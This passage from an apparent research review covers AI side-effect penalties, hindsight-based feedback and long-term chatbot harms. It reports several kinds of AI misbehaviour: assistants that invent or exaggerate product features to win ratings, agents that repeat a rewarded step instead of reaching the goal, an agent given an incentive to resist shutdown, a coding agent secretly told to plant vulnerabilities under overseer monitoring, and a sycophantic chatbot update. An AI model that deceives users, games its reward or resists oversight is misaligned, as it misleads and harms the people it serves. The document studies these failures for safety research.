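| Open the door and step out | Outside, door open, vase intact | 1: the vase will now break, and it would have survived if the agent had stayed in | 0: the vase is intact, as it would be if the agent had stayed in |
| Then go to the store with the door open | At the store, vase broken | 0: the vase would also have broken if the agent had stood still outside | 1: the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed in |
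| Or close the door first, then go | At the store, vase intact | 0: the vase is better off than if the agent had stood still | 0: the vase is intact in both cases |
| **Total with the door left open** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Total with the door closed** | | 1 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Closing the door takes effort and doesn't reduce the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. No value of λ makes closing the door the best choice. The agent stays home if λ is high and goes out without closing the door if λ is low.

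Attainable utility preservation makes the problem worse because it penalises increases in attainable utility as well as decreases. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so an agent that closes the door is penalised a second time, for preventing the break.

With inaction from the start, the baseline remains a world in which nobody opened the door, so closing it lowers the total penalty from 1 to 0. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend this baseline for delayed effects.

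### Undoing the task

Using inaction from the start as the baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt towards the edge, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continues after the rescue. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

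This is called offsetting. Closing the front door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of each action. Opening the door is only a means of reaching the store, so the agent should undo its effects, whereas the purpose of the rescue is to keep the vase intact. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the baseline of inaction from the start allows both.

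They propose using the task reward to specify which results must last. The agent would earn reward for every step at which the vase is intact, and would lose that reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. Second, many tasks have no distinct finished state. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to protect whatever follows from reaching the goal, while leaving the agent free to undo everything else. This works only if a causal graph is available and the task has a definite goal, and they regard offsetting as unsolved.

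In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider the compromise of judging a whole plan over a fixed period instead of one action at a time. The agent that plans its trip to the store would get credit for closing the door. But it might also undo part of its task within that period, and effects that appear later would escape the penalty. Naiff and Goel worry less about short-term offsetting than about reversing old changes, because people may have come to depend on them. For instance, removing a bridge after a year does not restore the situation that existed before it was built.

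### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues (2019) scored combinations of baseline and measure from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. A badly chosen penalty could be worse than none. On the sushi task, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. On the conveyor-belt vase task, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability with inaction from the start scored 0 because of offsetting. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well on these tasks and on a third, in which the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner. These tests used a perfect model of the environment to compute the effects of doing nothing.

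Turner and colleagues tested their method on five gridworlds. It passed all five, while an ordinary learning agent passed two. A version that used inaction from the start as its baseline failed only the offsetting test, and a version that penalised only losses failed only the off-switch test. The version without rollouts also failed only that test, as expected from the calculation above. This is direct evidence that rollouts help with delay, although the delay in this test was only two steps.

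The 2020 method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In deterministic worlds, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode (interference in the sushi task and side effects in the others).

| Method | Sushi | Vase in the path | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
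| Reward for staying able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, inaction from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, inaction from the start, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact calculation worked perfectly where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a small board with three boxes. The neural network that replaced it removed about two thirds of the side effects there. None of these tasks includes a delayed side effect like the one in the door example, so the only support for using inaction from the start as a remedy for delay is the argument itself.

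### When doing nothing is dangerous

Inaction rollouts produce the wrong penalty for actions that need a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can jump in the simulation but can't then prepare to land, because the rollout allows it no further actions. The penalty therefore includes a fall that would never happen. In the same way, a rollout would count a surgeon's first incision as a fatal wound because it leaves out the rest of the operation.

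They propose simulating the agent's own policy after the action. *(In)action rollouts*, a post on the same technique, also notes that the simulated policy doesn't have to be inaction. Simulating the agent's policy would fix the jump, but it requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas the original rollouts only required a model of inaction. It also makes the penalty depend on a forecast of the agent's behaviour. An agent whose policy includes closing the front door would receive no penalty for opening it. Once outside, however, the agent again has nothing to gain from closing the door, so the forecast is only right if the agent sticks to its plan.

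Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If an agent is driving along a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define a baseline that works for every task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default for each task, but they consider this an open problem for tasks that require continuous control.

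Weather is chaotic, so even a small movement can eventually change it. Almost every action therefore has a large effect in a simulation that is long and accurate enough, and better prediction makes the agent more reluctant to act. One proposed remedy is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of comparing two particular futures. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea.

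Comparing probabilities has its own drawback, since it can miss effects that cancel out on average. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. If it always stops the person but breaks the vase itself 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase doesn't change. The comparison therefore shows no effect, just as the two medical treatments of Richens and colleagues had the same average survival. The effect shows up only if both futures contain the same chance events. Krakovna and colleagues note that a simulator could arrange this by reusing its random numbers, but that it is unclear how to do it anywhere else.

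### Adjusting the penalty during use

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in testing rather than in training, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). ToolEmu, for example, uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the agent can take risky actions without real consequences.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, return to the penalty itself and address the choice of λ. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, and Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction can take an agent from inaction straight to unsafe behaviour. Overman and Bayati let the method adjust λ while the agent works. They also replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models. The penalty for an action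 is the sum, over the overseers, of the absolute difference between the score for that action and the score for a cautious default action. After each action, the weight changes according to

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

In the simplest case, $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. The operator chooses α, the acceptable rate of violations, and η scales the adjustments. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015, so λ holds steady when 1 action in 20 is a violation. The operator can therefore set an interpretable limit and use the method to compute the coefficient.

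In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote three candidate patches for each of 300 software issues. About half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security vulnerability into the most thorough patch. With a target of 5%, the method accepted a patch with a planted vulnerability in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% without a penalty. It solved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% for always taking the default patch and 29.0% for ignoring the overseers, so it lost most of the possible gain. In a gridworld where the danger rose and fell with the seasons, the method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed λ, at nearly the same violation rate (22.9% and 22.5%).

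In these experiments, the method learned immediately whether each action had been a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that it can also work with late feedback. If the result of every action arrives within D further actions, the violation rate over the first n actions is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+D+1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The effect of the delay shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the long-run guarantee doesn't require prompt feedback.

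But reaching the long run can take years. In the earlier example of a system that takes 1 million actions a day and whose harms take 60 days to appear, D is 60 million. For the first 60 days, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. It takes at least 6 billion actions, or more than 16 years, for the bound to come within one percentage point of the target. This is a worst case, and the actual rate could settle sooner. But if every result takes the full 60 days, λ stays at the operator's initial guess for that whole period. A high starting λ makes this period safer, but the agent then mostly chooses the default.

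The feedback also has to be complete, because systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't cancel out over time. If the monitor misses half of all violations, the method will hold the detected rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings reliable labels arrive only for some actions, and that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Each harmless action lowers λ a little and only a violation raises it again, so the method finds the limit of safe behaviour only after a violation has occurred.

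Their proof also assumes that the default action never does harm. In the door example, this assumption fails once the door is open. If the default is to stand still, the wind breaks the vase, and raising λ only makes the agent more likely to stand still.

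## A shopping assistant trained on ratings given before the purchase is tested

Side-effect penalties use forecasts from a simulator, but chatbot training usually relies on forecasts by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

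Training on immediate ratings works well when a rater can see right away whether a response succeeded, as with a summary, but the value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it. A shopper who rates a chat about televisions before buying one is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and much of what the shopper knows about the televisions comes from the chatbot. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies how training on such ratings affects an assistant. It also tests a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

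### Foresight and hindsight

Let s be the state of the world after the chat, including the features that each television really has. Let z be the customer's state of mind, and EU(s,z) the utility that the customer can expect from then on. The foresight value averages this utility over the customer's own beliefs b about the world:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

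The hindsight value averages it over the beliefs of a world model, $P_W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because the chat affects what the customer buys. Their state of mind also affects the estimate of how good the purchase will be, but only in the first formula.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A purchase without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. If the assistant instead claims that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the foresight value is 0.95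 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, while the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight therefore reinforces the false claim. Liang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour positive illusion, in which the assistant invents or exaggerates good features and plays down bad ones.

A chatbot can also influence the reward model when developers retrain that model on ratings of the chatbot's own responses. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that standard training ignores this influence and can break down as a result. RLHS addresses only the chatbot's influence on the rater's beliefs.

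### Showing the outcome before the rating

Developers could wait to ask for ratings until customers have used their purchases, but this is slow and exposes people to bad advice. In RLHS, a real or simulated customer chats with the assistant and makes a decision. A world model then simulates the result, for example whether the chosen television has 8K resolution, and the rater judges the service after seeing it. Training then proceeds as in RLHF.

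The method requires that the predicted outcome of a purchase not depend on what the assistant said. The chat may influence which television the customer buys, but not whether that television has 8K resolution. If the prediction did depend on the chat, the assistant could learn to write text that makes the world model predict happy customers. If the world model is a language model, designers can meet the requirement by leaving the chat out of its prompt.

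Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant's own model can serve as the simulator, because the assistant gains nothing by distorting predictions that don't depend on its words. They are right, but the simulator's errors can still do harm. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap televisions never break, the assistant will get better ratings for recommending them, and training will reinforce those recommendations. An assistant built on the same model is likely to make the same mistake, so it won't correct the simulator's.

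The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the part it leaves out can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it takes about 460 steps for this bound to fall to 1, the most that a single step can earn. The bound has no term for errors within the simulation.

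### What the assistants learned

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation the customer had one requirement and three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The assistant saw the full table of features, and the customer had to ask about them.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small models by current standards. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the service of two stores. Each setting had 10,000 such comparisons for training. Liang and colleagues trained the assistants with PPO, in which the assistant keeps writing new responses and receiving scores, and with DPO, in which it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled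 from −1 to 1.

| Training | When the judge rated the service | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

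The assistants trained on immediate ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, which would have scored 0. PPO did more damage than DPO, probably because it searches more actively for responses that score well. Using the assistant's own model as the simulator reduced utility somewhat but still prevented most of the harm.

The training also affected accuracy outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up that reuses the models trained on immediate ratings, reports that this training made them systematically more indifferent to the truth.

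### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and chose whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

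| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between an assistant that mostly led to regret and one that mostly didn't. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the second assistant, which hadn't been trained on such ratings, but showed no significant correlation for the first, which had.

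The delay in this study was very short. The median participant finished in just under five minutes. Participants were paid $1.10, and none of them spent their own money or used the product. The experimenters already knew the outcome, which was a single fact in a product table. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios, so it covers far fewer situations than the number of participants might suggest.

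The evidence that the simulated judge resembles real people is similarly limited. In a separate study, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority on all ten. With so few scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 74%.

RLHS also doesn't enforce a limit on harm, and it has no setting for choosing an acceptable regret rate.

### Harm that the outcome doesn't reveal

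In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A costs $950 and option B costs $770, and both have adjustable racks. Option C costs $584, but its description doesn't mention the racks. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes said that only option A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked like a success, but the customer had paid $180 too much.

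In most of their experiments, Liang and colleagues used partial hindsight, where the rater learned about the chosen product but not the others, so the assistant could withhold information without being penalized. Their oracle version reveals everything to the rater, which is easy with three products in a table. In general, though, the rater would need to know what would have happened under better advice, the same counterfactual that Richens and colleagues' definition of harm depends on.

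### Outcomes that nobody can look up

Advice about a marriage or a career can't be checked against a table of right answers. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, which shows that real hindsight can be collected. But collecting it took weeks, and the trial measured the average effect on the group, not whether each piece of advice helped.

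Asking raters to think further ahead is quicker, but their ratings are still forecasts. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked advice by what the person would most want now and by what would help in the longer term. The paper acknowledges that both rankings are predictions. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which an immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. A language model wrote the scenarios, including the conflicts, so the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone can foresee such conflicts in real life.

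Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose three training signals for long-term outcomes, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each response for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's perspective. The second uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from the first part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by how much people later regret them. Only the third uses observed outcomes, and the first two are predictive proxies that would need to be validated against such outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues concede that follow-up surveys can be biased, sparse and intrusive. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement and immediate approval, whose long-term effects go unaudited, and cite OpenAI's withdrawal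 of an overly flattering ChatGPT update as a warning.

Better simulators could make hindsight easier to obtain, but it is hard to tell whether a simulator is good enough. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compares language models that play the user in tests of AI agents. Some of these simulated users volunteered more information than they should have. In successful runs with them, the agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call per run, but received the same reward. Training on such runs would probably teach an agent to ask too few questions, although the paper didn't test this.

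*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation system on simulated user reactions. Over ten rounds, the system earned the highest total reward inside the simulator, but a system that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors could do the same. The paper therefore calls the simulator a useful proxy and not an oracle. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulate 60 days of a person's everyday life. They report that the simulation contains more meaningful events and less repetition than simpler methods produce, but these results measure plausibility and don't show that a real person's life would go the same way.

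*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events instead of inventing outcomes. After each simulated day, one version of the agent receives a record of its past commitments, how events turned out and how many false alarms it raised. The feedback is quick because the events have already happened. But a replay can't show how the agent would have changed events, so it suits forecasts and alerts better than advice that changes what people do.

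### Simulating the effects on society

A bad television recommendation disappoints one buyer, but advice to a company or government can harm people who never saw the advice. *Beyond Reactive Safety* extends simulation to this kind of harm. A language model reads a request and a draft response, then lists events that could follow if somebody acted on the response. It then lists what could follow each of those events, and so on, producing a branching graph. Each event has a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time frame of days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth or when every new event is unlikely.

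The method then picks the most likely and most severe events and identifies the groups they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. The model describes each group's probable concerns, and the chatbot uses these descriptions to rewrite its response. Developers can also train the chatbot on the rewritten responses so that no simulation is needed during use.

In one test, an engineering manager asked for software that detects when a car is being tested for emissions and adjusts the engine to pass. The first draft explained how to build it. The simulation predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised response advised against the plan. The scenario is the Volkswagen emissions scandal with the names and dates removed. The scandal is still in the model's training data, so the test may show recall more than foresight.

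The paper reports an improvement of over 20% in accuracy at classifying the requests in its 100 indirect-harm scenarios. A language model wrote the requests and drafted their possible consequences. Human annotators then checked whether the reasoning led to a harm that made sense, but nobody observed any of the harms. The labels therefore favour harms that a language model can imagine and a person finds plausible.

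GPT-4o judged the rewritten responses against those from three other methods on three existing safety benchmarks. When an uncensored 13-billion-parameter model wrote the responses and GPT-4o-mini ran the simulation, the rewritten responses won 92% to 95% of comparisons on AdvBench, 76% to 83% on SafeRLHF and 52% to 61% on WildGuardMix. When GPT-4o-mini did both, they won only 50% to 55% on WildGuardMix and lost 39% to 41%. Many of the requests in these benchmarks are openly harmful, so the results mostly concern harm that a model can recognise without forecasting far ahead.

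The weaker results on WildGuardMix are also relevant to the independence condition in RLHS. That benchmark hides harmful requests inside long stories, and the paper reports that such stories made the consequences harder to project, so wording can affect the forecast. The simulator gets the advice from the draft response, and reassuring language in that draft could lead it to predict milder consequences. A designer could try to prevent this by giving the simulator only a plain summary of the advised action.

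An analysis classified 71.6% of the errors in the simulated events as causal inconsistencies, meaning that one event didn't plausibly lead to the next. The paper doesn't give the overall error rate. It acknowledges that the method doesn't model uncertainty, which accumulates quickly over a chain of events. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 17% chance. A harm constraint would need that overall probability, which labels such as "medium" don't give.

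A good forecast doesn't guarantee a safe response. When a user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery, the simulation identified the people who would suffer. The rewritten response urged the user to reconsider but then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

The shopping assistant went wrong because it could mislead its raters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that training can also fail when the raters' forecasts are perfect. People often approve of a step because it leads toward a goal. If a learning algorithm treats that approval as a reward for the step itself, the system may keep repeating the step and never reach the goal.

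Their example has three states, which can be called the common state, the means and the end. The common state gives a reward of 0, the means gives −1 and the end gives a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the means. There it can stay or move on to the end, which always sends it back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and it earns an average of

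$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.97.

Suppose a proxy is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives a reward of 5 instead of −1. A reward of 5 is only a twentieth of the reward for the end.

| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the means | 5 | −1 |

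An agent that maximises the proxy stays at the means and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the means is enough to cause this. The agent can rarely reach the end, so a small reward at every step adds up to more than the large reward there.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake in general as a proxy $\hat r$ that mixes the true reward r with the long-run value $V_*$, which measures how much future reward a state leads to under the best policy:

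$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad c>0,\; 0<\beta\le 1.$$

The constants c and k only change the scale and the zero point, and β is the degree of mixing. The theorem is that, however small the minimum degree of mixing, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example, the means has a long-run value of about 97 relative to the common state, close to the end's 99, because it leads straight to the end. A degree of mixing just above 2% is therefore enough to produce the worst result.

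Ordinary training from human comparisons can cause this mixing. Suppose raters compare single steps and correctly account for the future each step leads to, but the algorithm treats their comparisons as judgments of the immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering all states, the algorithm learns the long-run value plus a constant instead of the reward. Showing raters longer stretches of behaviour reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it.

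They point to an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then gradually lengthen the time. If the reward model rewards each one-minute success, the AI can keep earning reward by never making the exercise harder, whereas a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The patient would never recover, even though each session would look like progress.

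The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for most real systems. They suggest that the danger is greatest when the valuable outcome is rare and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. A known safeguard is to reward changes in long-run value instead of the value itself. In the example, the agent would gain about 97 on entering the means state and 2 on reaching the end state, then lose 99 on returning to the common state. These bonuses cancel out over each cycle, and staying in the means state earns no bonus. But the safeguard needs separate estimates of reward and long-run value, and a single rating at the end of a chat combines the two.

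## Chatbots and harm that builds up over weeks of conversation

When a chatbot's bad advice about a television leads to a bad purchase, a rater who sees the purchase can judge the advice. Other harms build up over weeks or months of conversation. A person may come to depend on a chatbot, withdraw from other people, become convinced of a delusion or lose a skill, even though every reply looks acceptable.

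### What a filter on single replies misses

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is spying on them. They tell a chatbot that tends to agree with people, and it replies sympathetically. The user treats the reply as weak evidence and multiplies the odds by 1.2, which raises the probability to 23%. After 20 such replies the user is 91% sure, although no single reply added more than five percentage points. The user wrongly counts each reply as new evidence, when the chatbot is mostly repeating what the user told it. A filter that tests each reply separately could miss the harm because each reply is only mildly sympathetic.

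Withdrawal from other people can build up in the same way. If each reply holds someone's attention for 30 seconds, 100 replies a day take up 25 hours a month. Whether those hours are a loss depends on what the person would otherwise have done with them.

Skills can fade even if every reply is correct, because the user stops practising. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise they needed to notice the AI's mistakes.

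Lowering the filter's threshold doesn't solve the problem. A sympathetic sentence that comforts one user may feed another's delusion, so a filter strict enough to stop the second case would also block the first. A check over a user's history would instead have to estimate something like

$$\hat H_T = E\big[W_T^{\text{default}}\big] - E\big[W_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T\big].$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the messages so far, $W_T$ is how well the user is doing at time $T$, and $W_T^{\text{default}}$ is how well the same user would be doing under some default, such as using the chatbot less. The operator has the messages, but to estimate the other two quantities it would also need to know about the user's sleep, friendships and work, and to compare the user with similar people who chatted less. Even using the messages raises a privacy problem, because the operator has to keep and analyse intimate conversations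 for months.

OpenAI has built a limited version of such a check. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs, written by a separate model, that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The post doesn't give the starting levels, so these gains don't show how often the system still fails. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and any error in them can affect later conversations. They also cover only acute danger, so a user slowly withdrawing from friends would not trigger one.

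### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

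Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for its behaviour, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results and user data, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

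The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger user test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured approval more precisely, and the update had increased approval. OpenAI caught the fault within days because flattery is easy to recognise in a single reply and because so many people used the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. A model that made people more dependent but flattered them less openly could pass the same tests and also go unnoticed through the first weekend.

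OpenAI has promised to block future releases based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when user tests look good. This gives testers' warnings more weight, but the reliability of those warnings is uncertain, because one correct warning doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

Around the same time, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of topic. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Participants talked about anything they liked,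 a set personal topic (such as what they were grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how history shaped technology).

Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life) from 1 to 5. The table gives regression coefficients for scores at the end of the trial, adjusted for starting scores, age and gender. A dash means the main results list no effect.

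| Comparison | Loneliness | Contact with people | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open topics | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The last row is correlational, because nobody assigned people to chat more. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't rule out the second explanation, since a breakup in the second week could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

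The first three rows compare randomly assigned groups after adjusting for the time people spent chatting, which itself depended on the assignment. People with the text version averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. The adjustment therefore removes from the comparison any harm that a voice does by keeping people talking. It also weakens randomisation's protection against bias, so the difference in minutes is the more secure experimental result.

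Averaged over all conditions, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people (both coefficients were −0.02). The study by Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

These effects are all small, but participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged only 27.65. The trial therefore can't show what happens to somebody who chats for hours. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also analysed ordinary use of the product and found that most sampled users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, while a small group of heavy users often had emotional ones. The heaviest tenth showed more signs of dependence and reported less contact with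 people. An average over all users, like the one in OpenAI's test of the April update, would largely hide such a group.

The row for personal topics also shows why it is hard to set a limit on harm. Compared with open conversation, these topics were associated with more loneliness but less dependence, so a rule that limited only one of the two would favour personal topics or not depending on which one it limited.

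### How OpenAI counts users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of crisis or of heavy attachment to ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

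The groups overlap, and the definition in the suicide row is broader for messages than for users. With 500 million weekly users, even 0.15% is 750,000 people.

To count sensitive conversations, OpenAI starts with what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the features of these conversations and to good and bad replies. Outside clinicians review the definitions, and automated systems then search for matching conversations. In their trial, Fang and colleagues used a broad classifier to look for a pattern such as loneliness or dependence, then narrower ones to look for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection.

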